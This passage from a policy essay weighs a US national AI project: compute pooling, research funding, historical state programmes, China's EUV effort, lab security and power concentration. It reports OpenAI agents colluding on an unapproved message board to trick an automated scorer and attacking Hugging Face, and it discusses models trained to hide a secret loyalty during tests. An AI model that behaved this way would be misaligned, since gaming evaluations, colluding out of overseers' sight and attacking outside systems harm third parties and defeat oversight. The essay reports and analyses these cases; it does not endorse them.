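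The state can also guard sites and screen staff, but this only protects an existing lead. Its most distinctive power would be to make rival companies pool their existing chips.

### How large a pooled project could get

Berg and Ho estimated what pooling could achieve by imagining a project started by the federal government that takes over most private AI computing and spends a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's at its peak. They did not recommend or predict such a project. They estimated that it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

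They made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from a budget:

training compute = money spent on chips × operations per second per dollar × running time × share of full speed

Their project spends the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme, which they put at $244 billion a year, for three years. Four-fifths of the money goes on hardware. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar of its price, and each year's chips provide 30 per cent more per dollar than the previous year's. If the chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, and using 8-bit numbers doubles that speed, the total is 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

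The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes that the United States keeps its share of the world's AI compute. This gives the project about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho put the resulting run at around 3 × 10^29 operations. With the same 100 days, 40 per cent and 8-bit numbers, the figure is

27,000,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^29

which is close to their headline number.

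Epoch AI had earlier judged that a training run of this size would probably be possible by 2030 without a national project, so the gain is about two years. Roughly half of that gain comes from pooling the country's AI compute. Pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before, which is about a year's growth, since the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

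A year's growth in compute is worth less than a year's lead over China, because methods improve too. If a follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a leader that multiplies its own by 4.5 adds

ln(4.5) / ln(15) = 0.56 years

or not quite seven months. The full two years of faster growth, a 16-fold increase, would add about a year. If merging the laboratories' staff, software and data centres held up research for six months, it would use up nearly all the benefit of pooling.

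Berg and Ho give other reasons to doubt that the project would speed up AI. Developers usually test their methods on intermediate-sized runs before attempting a very large one, and more funding would not eliminate the time those tests take. A war over Taiwan might persuade the US government to start the project while also cutting off most of its chip supply.

Much of the estimate has also become outdated since July 2025. Private companies now spend about three times as much in a year as the hypothetical project did, without an Apollo-sized budget from Congress. Nvidia alone will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If American companies get three-quarters of them, their total, including Google's own chips and older ones, could pass 27 million well before the end of 2027. The acceleration from more funding has therefore largely happened already, and a government project would now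 mainly help by pooling chips.

A single huge training run has also become a less obvious goal. If SemiAnalysis is right that pretraining now takes only 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, most of the benefit of extra chips lies in post-training and experiments, which do not require all the chips to work on one job. The run that Berg and Ho describe would occupy nearly every leading AI chip in the country for 100 days. During that time the companies could hardly serve their customers, so the project would have to replace their lost income or leave them to bear the loss.

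In 2026, the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, suspended parts of their training because of accidents, not a shortage of compute. More chips could have ended those pauses sooner only by letting the companies run more safety experiments.

### Does public research money draw in private money?

Economists have long disagreed about whether government research funding adds to private research or displaces it. Comparing industries that receive more and less funding cannot settle the question, because governments tend to fund industries that are growing anyway. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) address this problem by studying defence research funding, which changes largely for military reasons, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. They predict how much defence money each industry would receive from such changes, then measure how much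 its companies spend on research. They use data on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France.

Moretti and colleagues find that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research leads to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. They estimated 4.3 per cent in the first version of their paper, according to ITIF (2019), an American technology policy institute. If the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $300 million, an extra $10 million of public money would bring in $15 million to $18 million of private money.

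This is good evidence against the claim that public research always crowds out private research. It is of limited use for frontier AI, though, because the balance between public and private money is so different. Applied mechanically, the same percentages would implausibly mean that a 10% increase in federal funding for Genesis, about $500 million, would lead the four firms to invest an extra $37 billion or more.

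The result is more plausible for the projects Genesis supports. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that industry has promised more than $200 million to Prometheus, the nuclear project that won the $60 million award. Some of the companies would probably have spent part of that money anyway.

Moretti and colleagues also find that public research in one country increases private research in the same industry in other countries. This is welcome when the research leads to a cure or a cleaner engine, but in a race between countries, rivals get some of the benefit. Their data cover rich democracies that trade freely with one another, so the effect on China might be smaller.

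The supply of skilled people is another limit. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that much of an increase in federal research spending goes into higher pay for scientists and engineers, since their number grows slowly. He thought studies that ignore this could overstate the spending's effect by 30 to 50 per cent. The problem would be worse in frontier AI, where a few thousand researchers already receive very high offers. A national project could hire these researchers, but mostly from the American companies it was meant to help.

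Wartime research contracts offer a more encouraging case. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid for radar, mass-produced penicillin and the early work on the atomic bomb. The office signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $500 million. Gross and Sampat traced the resulting patents and compared places and technologies that received much of the money with those that received little. The heavily funded ones had more patents, new high-technology companies and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s and seem to have grown partly because inventors and companies gathered where others already were.

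The office usually paid universities and companies to work on problems in their own laboratories. It also entered fields, such as microwave radar, that had few private funders. The study is therefore better evidence for broad public funding of research than for a single guarded site. It measures where and in what fields invention happened. It cannot establish that the war made the country more inventive overall, because the same scientists would have done other work in peacetime.

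### Two earlier computing projects

Governments have tried to win an AI race before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort that cost about $400 million. It brought together researchers lent by the country's main computer makers to build machines that could reason, answer questions and understand ordinary language.

The project bet on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. To do this quickly, its engineers built special machines with up to several hundred processors, which came close to their speed targets. Hardly anyone wanted the machines, because ordinary computers had improved so fast and because writing down enough rules to capture everyday knowledge proved far too slow. The ministry gave the software away in 1992.

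The ministry correctly predicted that AI would need many processors working at once, as every leading model does today. But it expected those processors to follow hand-written rules, whereas modern systems learn from examples. Its mistake was to commit the hardware, the software and most of the budget to one theory of intelligence at the start.

Fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 1983. The program spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA promised to demonstrate a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It hoped that these fixed goals would speed up development of the chips, parallel computers, speech recognition, and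 machine vision they required.

The parts fell behind schedule. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows could confuse it. DARPA ended that work in the late 1980s, cut its funding for rule-based systems and moved money towards faster computers. The initiative never produced the general machine intelligence its founders had imagined, though it paid for lasting advances in parallel computing and speech recognition. In 1989 a DARPA-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University steered a van with a small neural network, an early form of the methods used today.

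DARPA did better than the Japanese ministry mainly because it funded more approaches and was willing to drop some of them. Both projects had small budgets by today's standards. The American one cost about $3 billion, adjusted for inflation, which the four companies spend in a day and a half. More money probably wouldn't have made either project succeed, because nobody yet had the data, chips or methods that made modern AI work.

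### China's chips as a live test

China has made a much larger bet on state direction. Its national chip investment fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $97 billion in all. Local governments, state banks and tax breaks have added much more. The four American firms spend $97 billion in seven weeks, but on finished chips and buildings, while China has been trying to create an industry that can make the chips.

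Some of China's state funding for chips was lost. In 2017 Hongxin, or HSMC, began building a chip factory in Wuhan with support from the local district. It announced an investment of about $20 billion and promised chips close to the world's best, although its founders had no track record in chipmaking. It hired a well-known former TSMC executive and bought an advanced ASML machine, then used the machine as collateral for a bank loan. The company ran out of money in 2020. The local government took it over and dismissed the staff in 2021, before the factory had produced a commercial chip.

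In 2022 China's anti-corruption investigators detained the head of the national fund, several managers of the firm that invested its money, and Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup. Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, had borrowed heavily to buy companies and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for crimes that included embezzling state assets worth 470 million yuan.

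Yet Unigroup also created YMTC, now a serious maker of storage memory. CXMT grew up with money from the city of Hefei and became highly profitable after years of losses. A third new memory company, Fujian Jinhua, stalled after Washington cut off its access to American tools in 2018. A private investor would accept several failures in return for one CXMT. But the Chinese state could wait longer than most private funds, few of which would have financed a decade of losses against South Korean competitors.

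Studies that look beyond the famous cases are less favourable. In a 2025 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao estimate that China's industrial policy costs about 4 per cent of GDP a year in cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land. That is roughly $750 billion, as much as the four American firms will invest this year, but the Chinese money is spread over many industries. They estimate that the policy lowers productivity across the economy by about 1.2 per cent, because labour and capital go to favoured firms that use them less well.

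In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Branstetter, Li and Ren examined subsidies to companies on China's stock exchanges between 2007 and 2018. They found little evidence that officials chose the more productive companies or that the subsidies made companies more productive later. Neither study tests whether the policy achieved independence from the United States, which is Beijing's main goal for chips. A country may accept lower productivity in exchange for security. But speed matters in a race, and subsidies that keep a weak firm in business also keep its engineers from working at a better one.

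China's privately funded AI companies can be roughly compared with its state-directed chip industry. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and private investors backed Moonshot. Their models are some months behind the best American ones, while the chip industry is years behind. The difference may be due more to the difficulty of the two tasks than to who directed them, since Chinese developers could rent foreign chips and copy foreign models, but SMIC could not get EUV machines.

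### The secret EUV programme

China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project in the current AI race. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

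Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Since 2019 China has offered chip specialists abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000, plus help with buying a home. Some recruits to the project work under false names. The team has taken parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and institutes, and keeps its own teams apart so that few people know the whole plan.

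The main weakness is the optics. Almost all materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with extremely precise mirrors. The team has struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

ASML had a prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. If China gets from prototype to chips by 2030, it will have taken about five years, compared with 18 for ASML. This is possible in principle because China knows that the method works and has people who have seen how it was done. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that success was "just a question of timeline". However, Reuters's account relies on anonymous sources, and a machine that has made its first working chip would still be far from one that can run day and night in a factory.

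News from 2026 is consistent with slow progress on several fronts. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China is developing its own EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source with an output of more than 15 watts. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that commercial machines need about 500 watts. The number of wafers a machine can expose per hour depends largely on the power of its light source, so a 15-watt source would expose only about 3 per cent as many.

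A second start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for a different design. The design uses solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers common in the industry, and its mirrors are assembled from many small pieces, according to iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). The company's founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop the light-sensitive coatings that EUV printing requires.

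Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes South Korean specialists who suspect that China makes announcements like these to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. They add that state-backed projects have to show results to keep their funding. The experts in the article doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years, though people inside the programme hope to have one much sooner.

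China has made more practical progress with immersion DUV, the older kind of lithography. In July a state-owned company, Aishengna, began producing immersion DUV machines after absorbing teams from two Chinese rivals, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). It planned to make about five this year and 20 in 2027. The machines are still far from ASML's standard and need more testing, but they would give SMIC a fallback if the Netherlands stopped selling or servicing ASML's machines. Beijing let several teams compete on these tools and merged them once one design was ready for production.

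### When direction helps

China's EUV programme meets most of the conditions under which state direction has worked. It has a clear test of success, which is whether the machine prints a working chip. Private investors would probably not have funded it alone, because success may take ten years and ASML could then undercut it if export controls ended. Several groups are trying different light sources, and Huawei is stacking logic dies in case none of them succeeds. The Manhattan Project met the same three conditions. So did early American work on EUV, which national laboratories carried out in the 1990s with money from Intel and other chipmakers, long before ASML could sell a machine.

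The failures had different causes. Japan's ministry chose one method before anyone knew which would work. Wuhan supported a company that private investors would have examined much more closely, and Unigroup kept borrowing because lenders assumed the state backed it. Short deadlines can also do harm. Genesis gives most of its teams nine months, after which perhaps a tenth will receive more money. Huxiu reports that some scientists fear this will reward quick results over basic research.

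Frontier AI in the United States meets few of the conditions that favour state funding and central direction. The target is vague, the market already exists, and merging the laboratories would tend to reduce the number of approaches tried in parallel. A director who had merged them in 2023 might well have put nearly all their resources into larger pretraining runs, the leading method at the time, and been slower to develop the reasoning models that appeared the next year.

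As a follower, China does not have to guess which kinds of model will work, because American companies show it every few months. Central direction is better suited to copying a known design than to finding a new one, so a national project could help China more than it would help the United States.

Some work around frontier AI fits the conditions for state support. Companies underinvest in power lines that everyone can use, in counterespionage that their customers will never notice, and in safety research whose results help their competitors. American factories for high-bandwidth memory would reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan and South Korea, though not for several years. A government can pay for all of these without choosing a method for building advanced AI or taking over a laboratory.

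The case for state funding would change if private money ran short. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five large technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. It also cites a Bank of America survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the companies to announce a spending cut within six months. If investors refused to cover the gap, filling it would cost the government about $127 billion a year, almost exactly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Public money could then keep American AI growing at its present speed. But taxpayers would be supporting an expansion that investors had judged unlikely to be profitable, and the government would find it hard to withdraw support from companies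 this large.

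## What would secrecy protect, and what would it cost?

The AI industry already has plenty of money, so protection against spies is one of the few things a government could add. An advantage in chips matters less if a rival can copy the models trained on them. A secret national project might guard the American lead better than companies do, but it would also keep information from people who could use it to make discoveries or find mistakes.

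### What a thief could take

| Target | What the thief gains | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model, without the cost of training it | Chips to run it, and the model soon becomes outdated |
| Methods | More from every chip in later training runs | Skilled staff, and chips that suit the methods |
| Outputs | Examples for training the thief's own model | Only the skills that appear in the answers |

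RAND, an American think tank, calls a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer, because they contain the results of its spending on data, algorithms and compute. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and question it without limit. But a country with a tenth as many chips can run only a tenth as many copies. Stealing the weights also saves a country that is six months behind only six months, unless the model speeds up that country's own research.

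A country short of chips probably gains more in the long run from stolen methods, because they raise the effective compute of every chip it owns. Suppose China stole methods three times as efficient as its own. If its effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, the theft would save it

ln(3) / ln(15) = 0.41 years

or about five months. If a chip shortage held its growth to sixfold, the same theft would save more than seven months, since China would need longer to get the same gain from new chips and its own research.

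Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying it over the network takes

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^5 bytes per second = 10^7 seconds

or 116 days, which gives the guards time to notice. A researcher can explain an important method over lunch, or take it to a new employer. Guarding the file is therefore not enough. To protect methods, a laboratory has to control what its own staff know and whom they talk to, and this makes research harder.

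### How well laboratories guard their models

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is still the usual starting point for judging a laboratory's security. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one and defines five security levels.

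| Level | Attackers a laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

*Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most frontier laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few may be attempting parts of SL4. No laboratory has published an independent audit that would confirm this. If the guess is right, a Chinese intelligence agency that made theft from them a priority would probably succeed.

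The known cases are less dramatic. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief could go undetected and a victim might not disclose the theft.

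Engineers are trying to turn SL5 into something companies can build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand the world's best hacking agencies while still letting researchers work productively. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that laboratories' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development. It notes that most leading Chinese models have open weights, so American spies have little to steal.

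### Szilard, Groves and the spies

Secrecy hampered the Manhattan Project, though historians disagree about how much. Groves relied on compartmentalisation, letting each worker know only what their own task required. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum, and workers could discuss their jobs only with certain supervisors.

Leo Szilard thought such rules had delayed the project by years. In February 1944 he wrote down his complaints for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, one of its senior administrators. His most serious complaint was about restrictions that predated Groves. From the autumn of 1940, officials stopped groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging ideas freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, while the chemist Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235. In *Proposed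 Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) claims that his group had made the necessary measurements but had too little contact with Urey's to realise that separated uranium could make a small bomb. British physicists who were free to discuss both subjects did realise it, and their government told Washington in mid-1941.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives a different reason for part of the delay. When the British report arrived, the chairman of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. An Australian physicist from the British programme had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. More open discussion among the scientists would have helped, but a more energetic chairman would have helped too.

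Szilard also believed that better-informed physicists would have invented cheaper ways to separate uranium. Later events give him some support. After the war, small teams got gas centrifuges to work by making fairly minor changes with existing engineering, and Ord calls these centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as other approaches. Ord blames the failure of wartime centrifuges on teams that settled on a basic design too early. A wider circle of engineers might have questioned that design sooner.

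Several of Szilard's other complaints are about authority more than secrecy. In September 1942 the Chicago laboratory was told to drop any reactor cooling system that could not deliver usable amounts of plutonium by spring 1944. Some of the scientists disobeyed, and DuPont chose their water-cooled design for the Hanford reactors. Szilard thought such orders came from giving power to people who knew only what others told them, which he believed was not enough.

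Groves argued in his memoir that compartmentalisation had made the project faster, because it kept people at their own work. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists as a crucial part of the project, but only one of many. Groves also had reason to discount Szilard's criticism. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), he recalls James Conant, Bush's colleague, warning him that Szilard wanted the scientists to run everything.

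The people Szilard criticised sometimes had better judgement than he did. He gave the Hanford reactors and the gaseous diffusion plant about an even chance of working, and both worked. He also complained that DuPont was wasting time on safety, but its cautious engineers had left room in the reactors for extra uranium. The added uranium kept the reactors running when a by-product of fission unexpectedly began to suppress the chain reaction.

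Groves allowed one large exception to compartmentalisation at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings for senior scientists to discuss one another's problems. Frontier AI research seems closer to the work at Los Alamos than to running a uranium plant, because one team's result often changes what another team should try. So strict compartmentalisation would probably slow an AI project more than it slowed the bomb project as a whole.

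Soviet spies still got through, and the openness at Los Alamos helped them. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in October 1944. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on details of its explosives, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, supplied a detailed design. But restrictions on ordinary workers could not have stopped John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, who sent Moscow a summary of the British bomb report in September 1941. Soviet intelligence may have read it before most of the American scientists who needed it.

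Secrecy can also give information away. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025) quotes Groves's memoir on his efforts to keep even small hints out of the press. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known scientists had stopped publishing and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released an official history of the project. It later removed a sentence about the by-product that choked reactors, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions learned that the problem was important.

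Ord infers that even if an AI group had security as good as Los Alamos's, its key ideas would leak within two months to two years. He accepts that the Soviets had an unusual advantage because many of their spies were communists who wanted no payment. But China's recruitment of former ASML engineers suggests that paying people can also work. The American lead is four to eight months, so a project that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe later might find its rival close behind before the safety work had begun.

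### Secret patents

Researchers can use wartime patents to measure some of the harm secrecy does. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, on subjects such as radar and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for much longer.

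Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and public patents would be misleading. Gross instead compares secret patents filed early in the war, which often stayed hidden for years, with those filed near its end, which became public within months. He looks at how often later patents cited each one, relative to other patents from the same field and year.

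Among firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The difference appears mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and fades in later ones. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work on these inventions for a few years, but not permanently.

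Firms that received secrecy orders at a high rate were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect came mostly from small firms and firms without government contracts. Gross also searched DuPont's product catalogues for new chemical terms. Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference between them and terms from other patents had disappeared.

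The orders kept inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but it doesn't show what spies had passed on.

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for inventions by the government's own research contractors, who could ask for permission to share secret work. A national AI project might likewise protect its own researchers from much of the harm of secrecy. Universities, start-ups and companies outside the project would then suffer most of that harm, because they could not read about the methods they were trying to build on.

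### Who would find the faults?

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice faults. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a given fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 27 per cent with three reviewers and 65 per cent with ten, provided they do not all tend to miss the same things.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can help uncover AI incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Testing models only before release would have missed this prototype.

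OpenAI then let three outside investigators into its offices for a total of six days: two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board.

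The investigators also looked for a motive. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and an automated scorer judged the answers. Much of the message board was about how to trick the scorer. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the attack seems to have grown out of an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. An explanation like this is useful to any laboratory that trains agents against automated scorers, including OpenAI's competitors.

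The investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI decided whom to admit and what to redact, although METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one investigator called the incident a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last.

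A classified programme could keep much of this scrutiny by giving security clearances to METR's staff, government testers and companies such as CrowdStrike, which checked some of OpenAI's findings. Inspectors with legal powers could stay for years and demand documents that OpenAI was free to withhold, so they might learn more than three visitors could in six days.

The losses from secrecy would come afterwards. Cleared evaluators could not publish their findings, so other laboratories might repeat the same mistake. The evaluators also could not appeal to the public if managers ignored them, and the programme might be able to withdraw their clearances. It would also exclude most foreign experts. An outside company that was attacked might be pressed to keep quiet, though in July it was the victim that raised the alarm. The State Department received incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's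 agents, and under secrecy an agency in that position might never learn whose agents had sent them.

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for inspection inside a secret programme. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, warned officials in 1974 that some older bombs might explode in an accident, but many of those bombs stayed in service for years. In 1990 a panel of scientists with security clearances, reporting to Congress, supported the engineers' call for safer designs. Such inspection can work, then, but slowly unless the inspectors answer to someone outside the programme with the power to act.

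Secrecy can also distort the decision whether to race. In the 1960 presidential election, the challenger claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. *Security Classification of Information*, a study of government secrecy, recounts that the government had contrary evidence from flights over Soviet territory but could not reveal it because the flights were secret. If both the American and Chinese AI projects were secret, voters would be equally unable to judge a claim that China was about to overtake the United States.

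The project might be able to keep weights and its most valuable methods secret while publishing what goes wrong. METR's report explained the behaviour of hundreds of agents without giving anyone the means to build them. But some safety findings reveal a dangerous ability or a useful training method, so officials would have to decide case by case what to publish. They would tend to withhold findings because they could be blamed for a leak.

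### One project or several?

A government can guard one site more easily than five, so a serious attempt at secrecy would create pressure to merge the laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines whether merging them would be wise.

A merger would stop American companies racing one another, which is its clearest benefit for safety. It might also reduce the number of chances for a disaster. If five independent projects each had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one failure would be 23 per cent. But the failures would not really be independent, and the projects could warn one another. Forethought adds that teams inside a single project may still compete, and that regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons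 to examine each other's products, publish safety research and sell systems that customers can trust.

It is uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money and better help from the government. But it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks, and a very large project would have more employees and buildings to protect. Forethought expects a merger to be more useful against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. It also argues that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

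Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and incentive to expose the project's misconduct. The project also wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might get weaker AI, later and at a higher price. It would also be closer to the government. Forethought notes that there is only one president, so the White House can work more closely with each project when there are fewer of them.

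Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident either way, but guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good. That guess depends partly on its view that the chance of AI escaping human control is below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentration of power to end the domestic race.

Two of its other assumptions looked weaker by the end of 2026. One was that regulating the domestic race was fairly feasible, but most American measures were still voluntary. The other was that the government would make several companies secure, but the best available guess is that most of them are well below SL5. Both points help the case for a single project, but less than they seem to, because a government that cannot regulate companies well may not run a project well either.

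### How a few people could escape control

Leaders usually need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. A third official obeyed, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office ten months later.

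AI labour could remove much of this protection. Suppose an illegal plan needs 500 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7 per cent

If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance is about 90 per cent. People in a real conspiracy influence one another, so these numbers only illustrate why its size matters.

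Courts and legislatures have the same weakness. Judges depend on officials to carry out their orders, and they can hear a case only if someone knows what happened and can complain. Congress can refuse to fund the project, but it depends on the project for information. Even a president may not ask for much information. In another interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said he did not know whether Roosevelt had ever inquired about the bomb project, and that Bush occasionally kept him informed.

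The people in charge could also keep the most capable model for themselves while inspectors and Congress used a weaker one. Or they could give a model a secret loyalty by training it to behave normally in tests but serve a particular person or group when it matters. If that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. By then, copies of it could be running government offices, military systems and the project's own security, so that person or group would not need to persuade anyone to take their side.

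The head of a private company could try the same thing, perhaps with less supervision than an official. But the company would face competitors with similar AI and a government it did not control. In a single state project, the same few people might command the best AI, the police and the armed forces.

Forethought proposes limiting what a single project may do. The project could train large models and test their safety, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. If there were several projects, they could be required to get a central body's approval before training much more capable models.

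Another of its proposals would require the leading project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this would limit the leader's advantage to about ten months. But China could then also steal the weights from any company that received them. Most of these safeguards conflict with secrecy in the same way, because they spread access to AI.

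Secret loyalties in a model need different precautions. Outside inspectors could examine the training data and keep their own records of every change to the model. No one person should be able to alter its instructions, and Congress and the courts could have the same version as the president. These measures would catch careless plotters, but researchers have no reliable test for a loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide.

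Rules are also easier to abandon than competition, as Forethought admits. A project without rivals would share its models only as long as someone made it, because it wouldn't need to sell them to survive, as competing companies do. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a powerful project from ignoring its own safeguards. Congress would therefore have to set the limits before any merger, while it could still refuse to fund the project.

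Congress did something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. The law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also set up a joint committee of Congress and required the commission to keep it fully informed. The committee had access to secrets that almost nobody else outside the programme could see. Over the years it became one of nuclear power's keenest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

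## How would China respond, and could an agreement hold?

China might respond to an American project with a crash programme of its own, as the Soviet Union did after the United States used the atomic bomb, though much depends on what China already wants from AI. Soviet scientists had worked on a bomb at a modest pace since 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of the crash programme.

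### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

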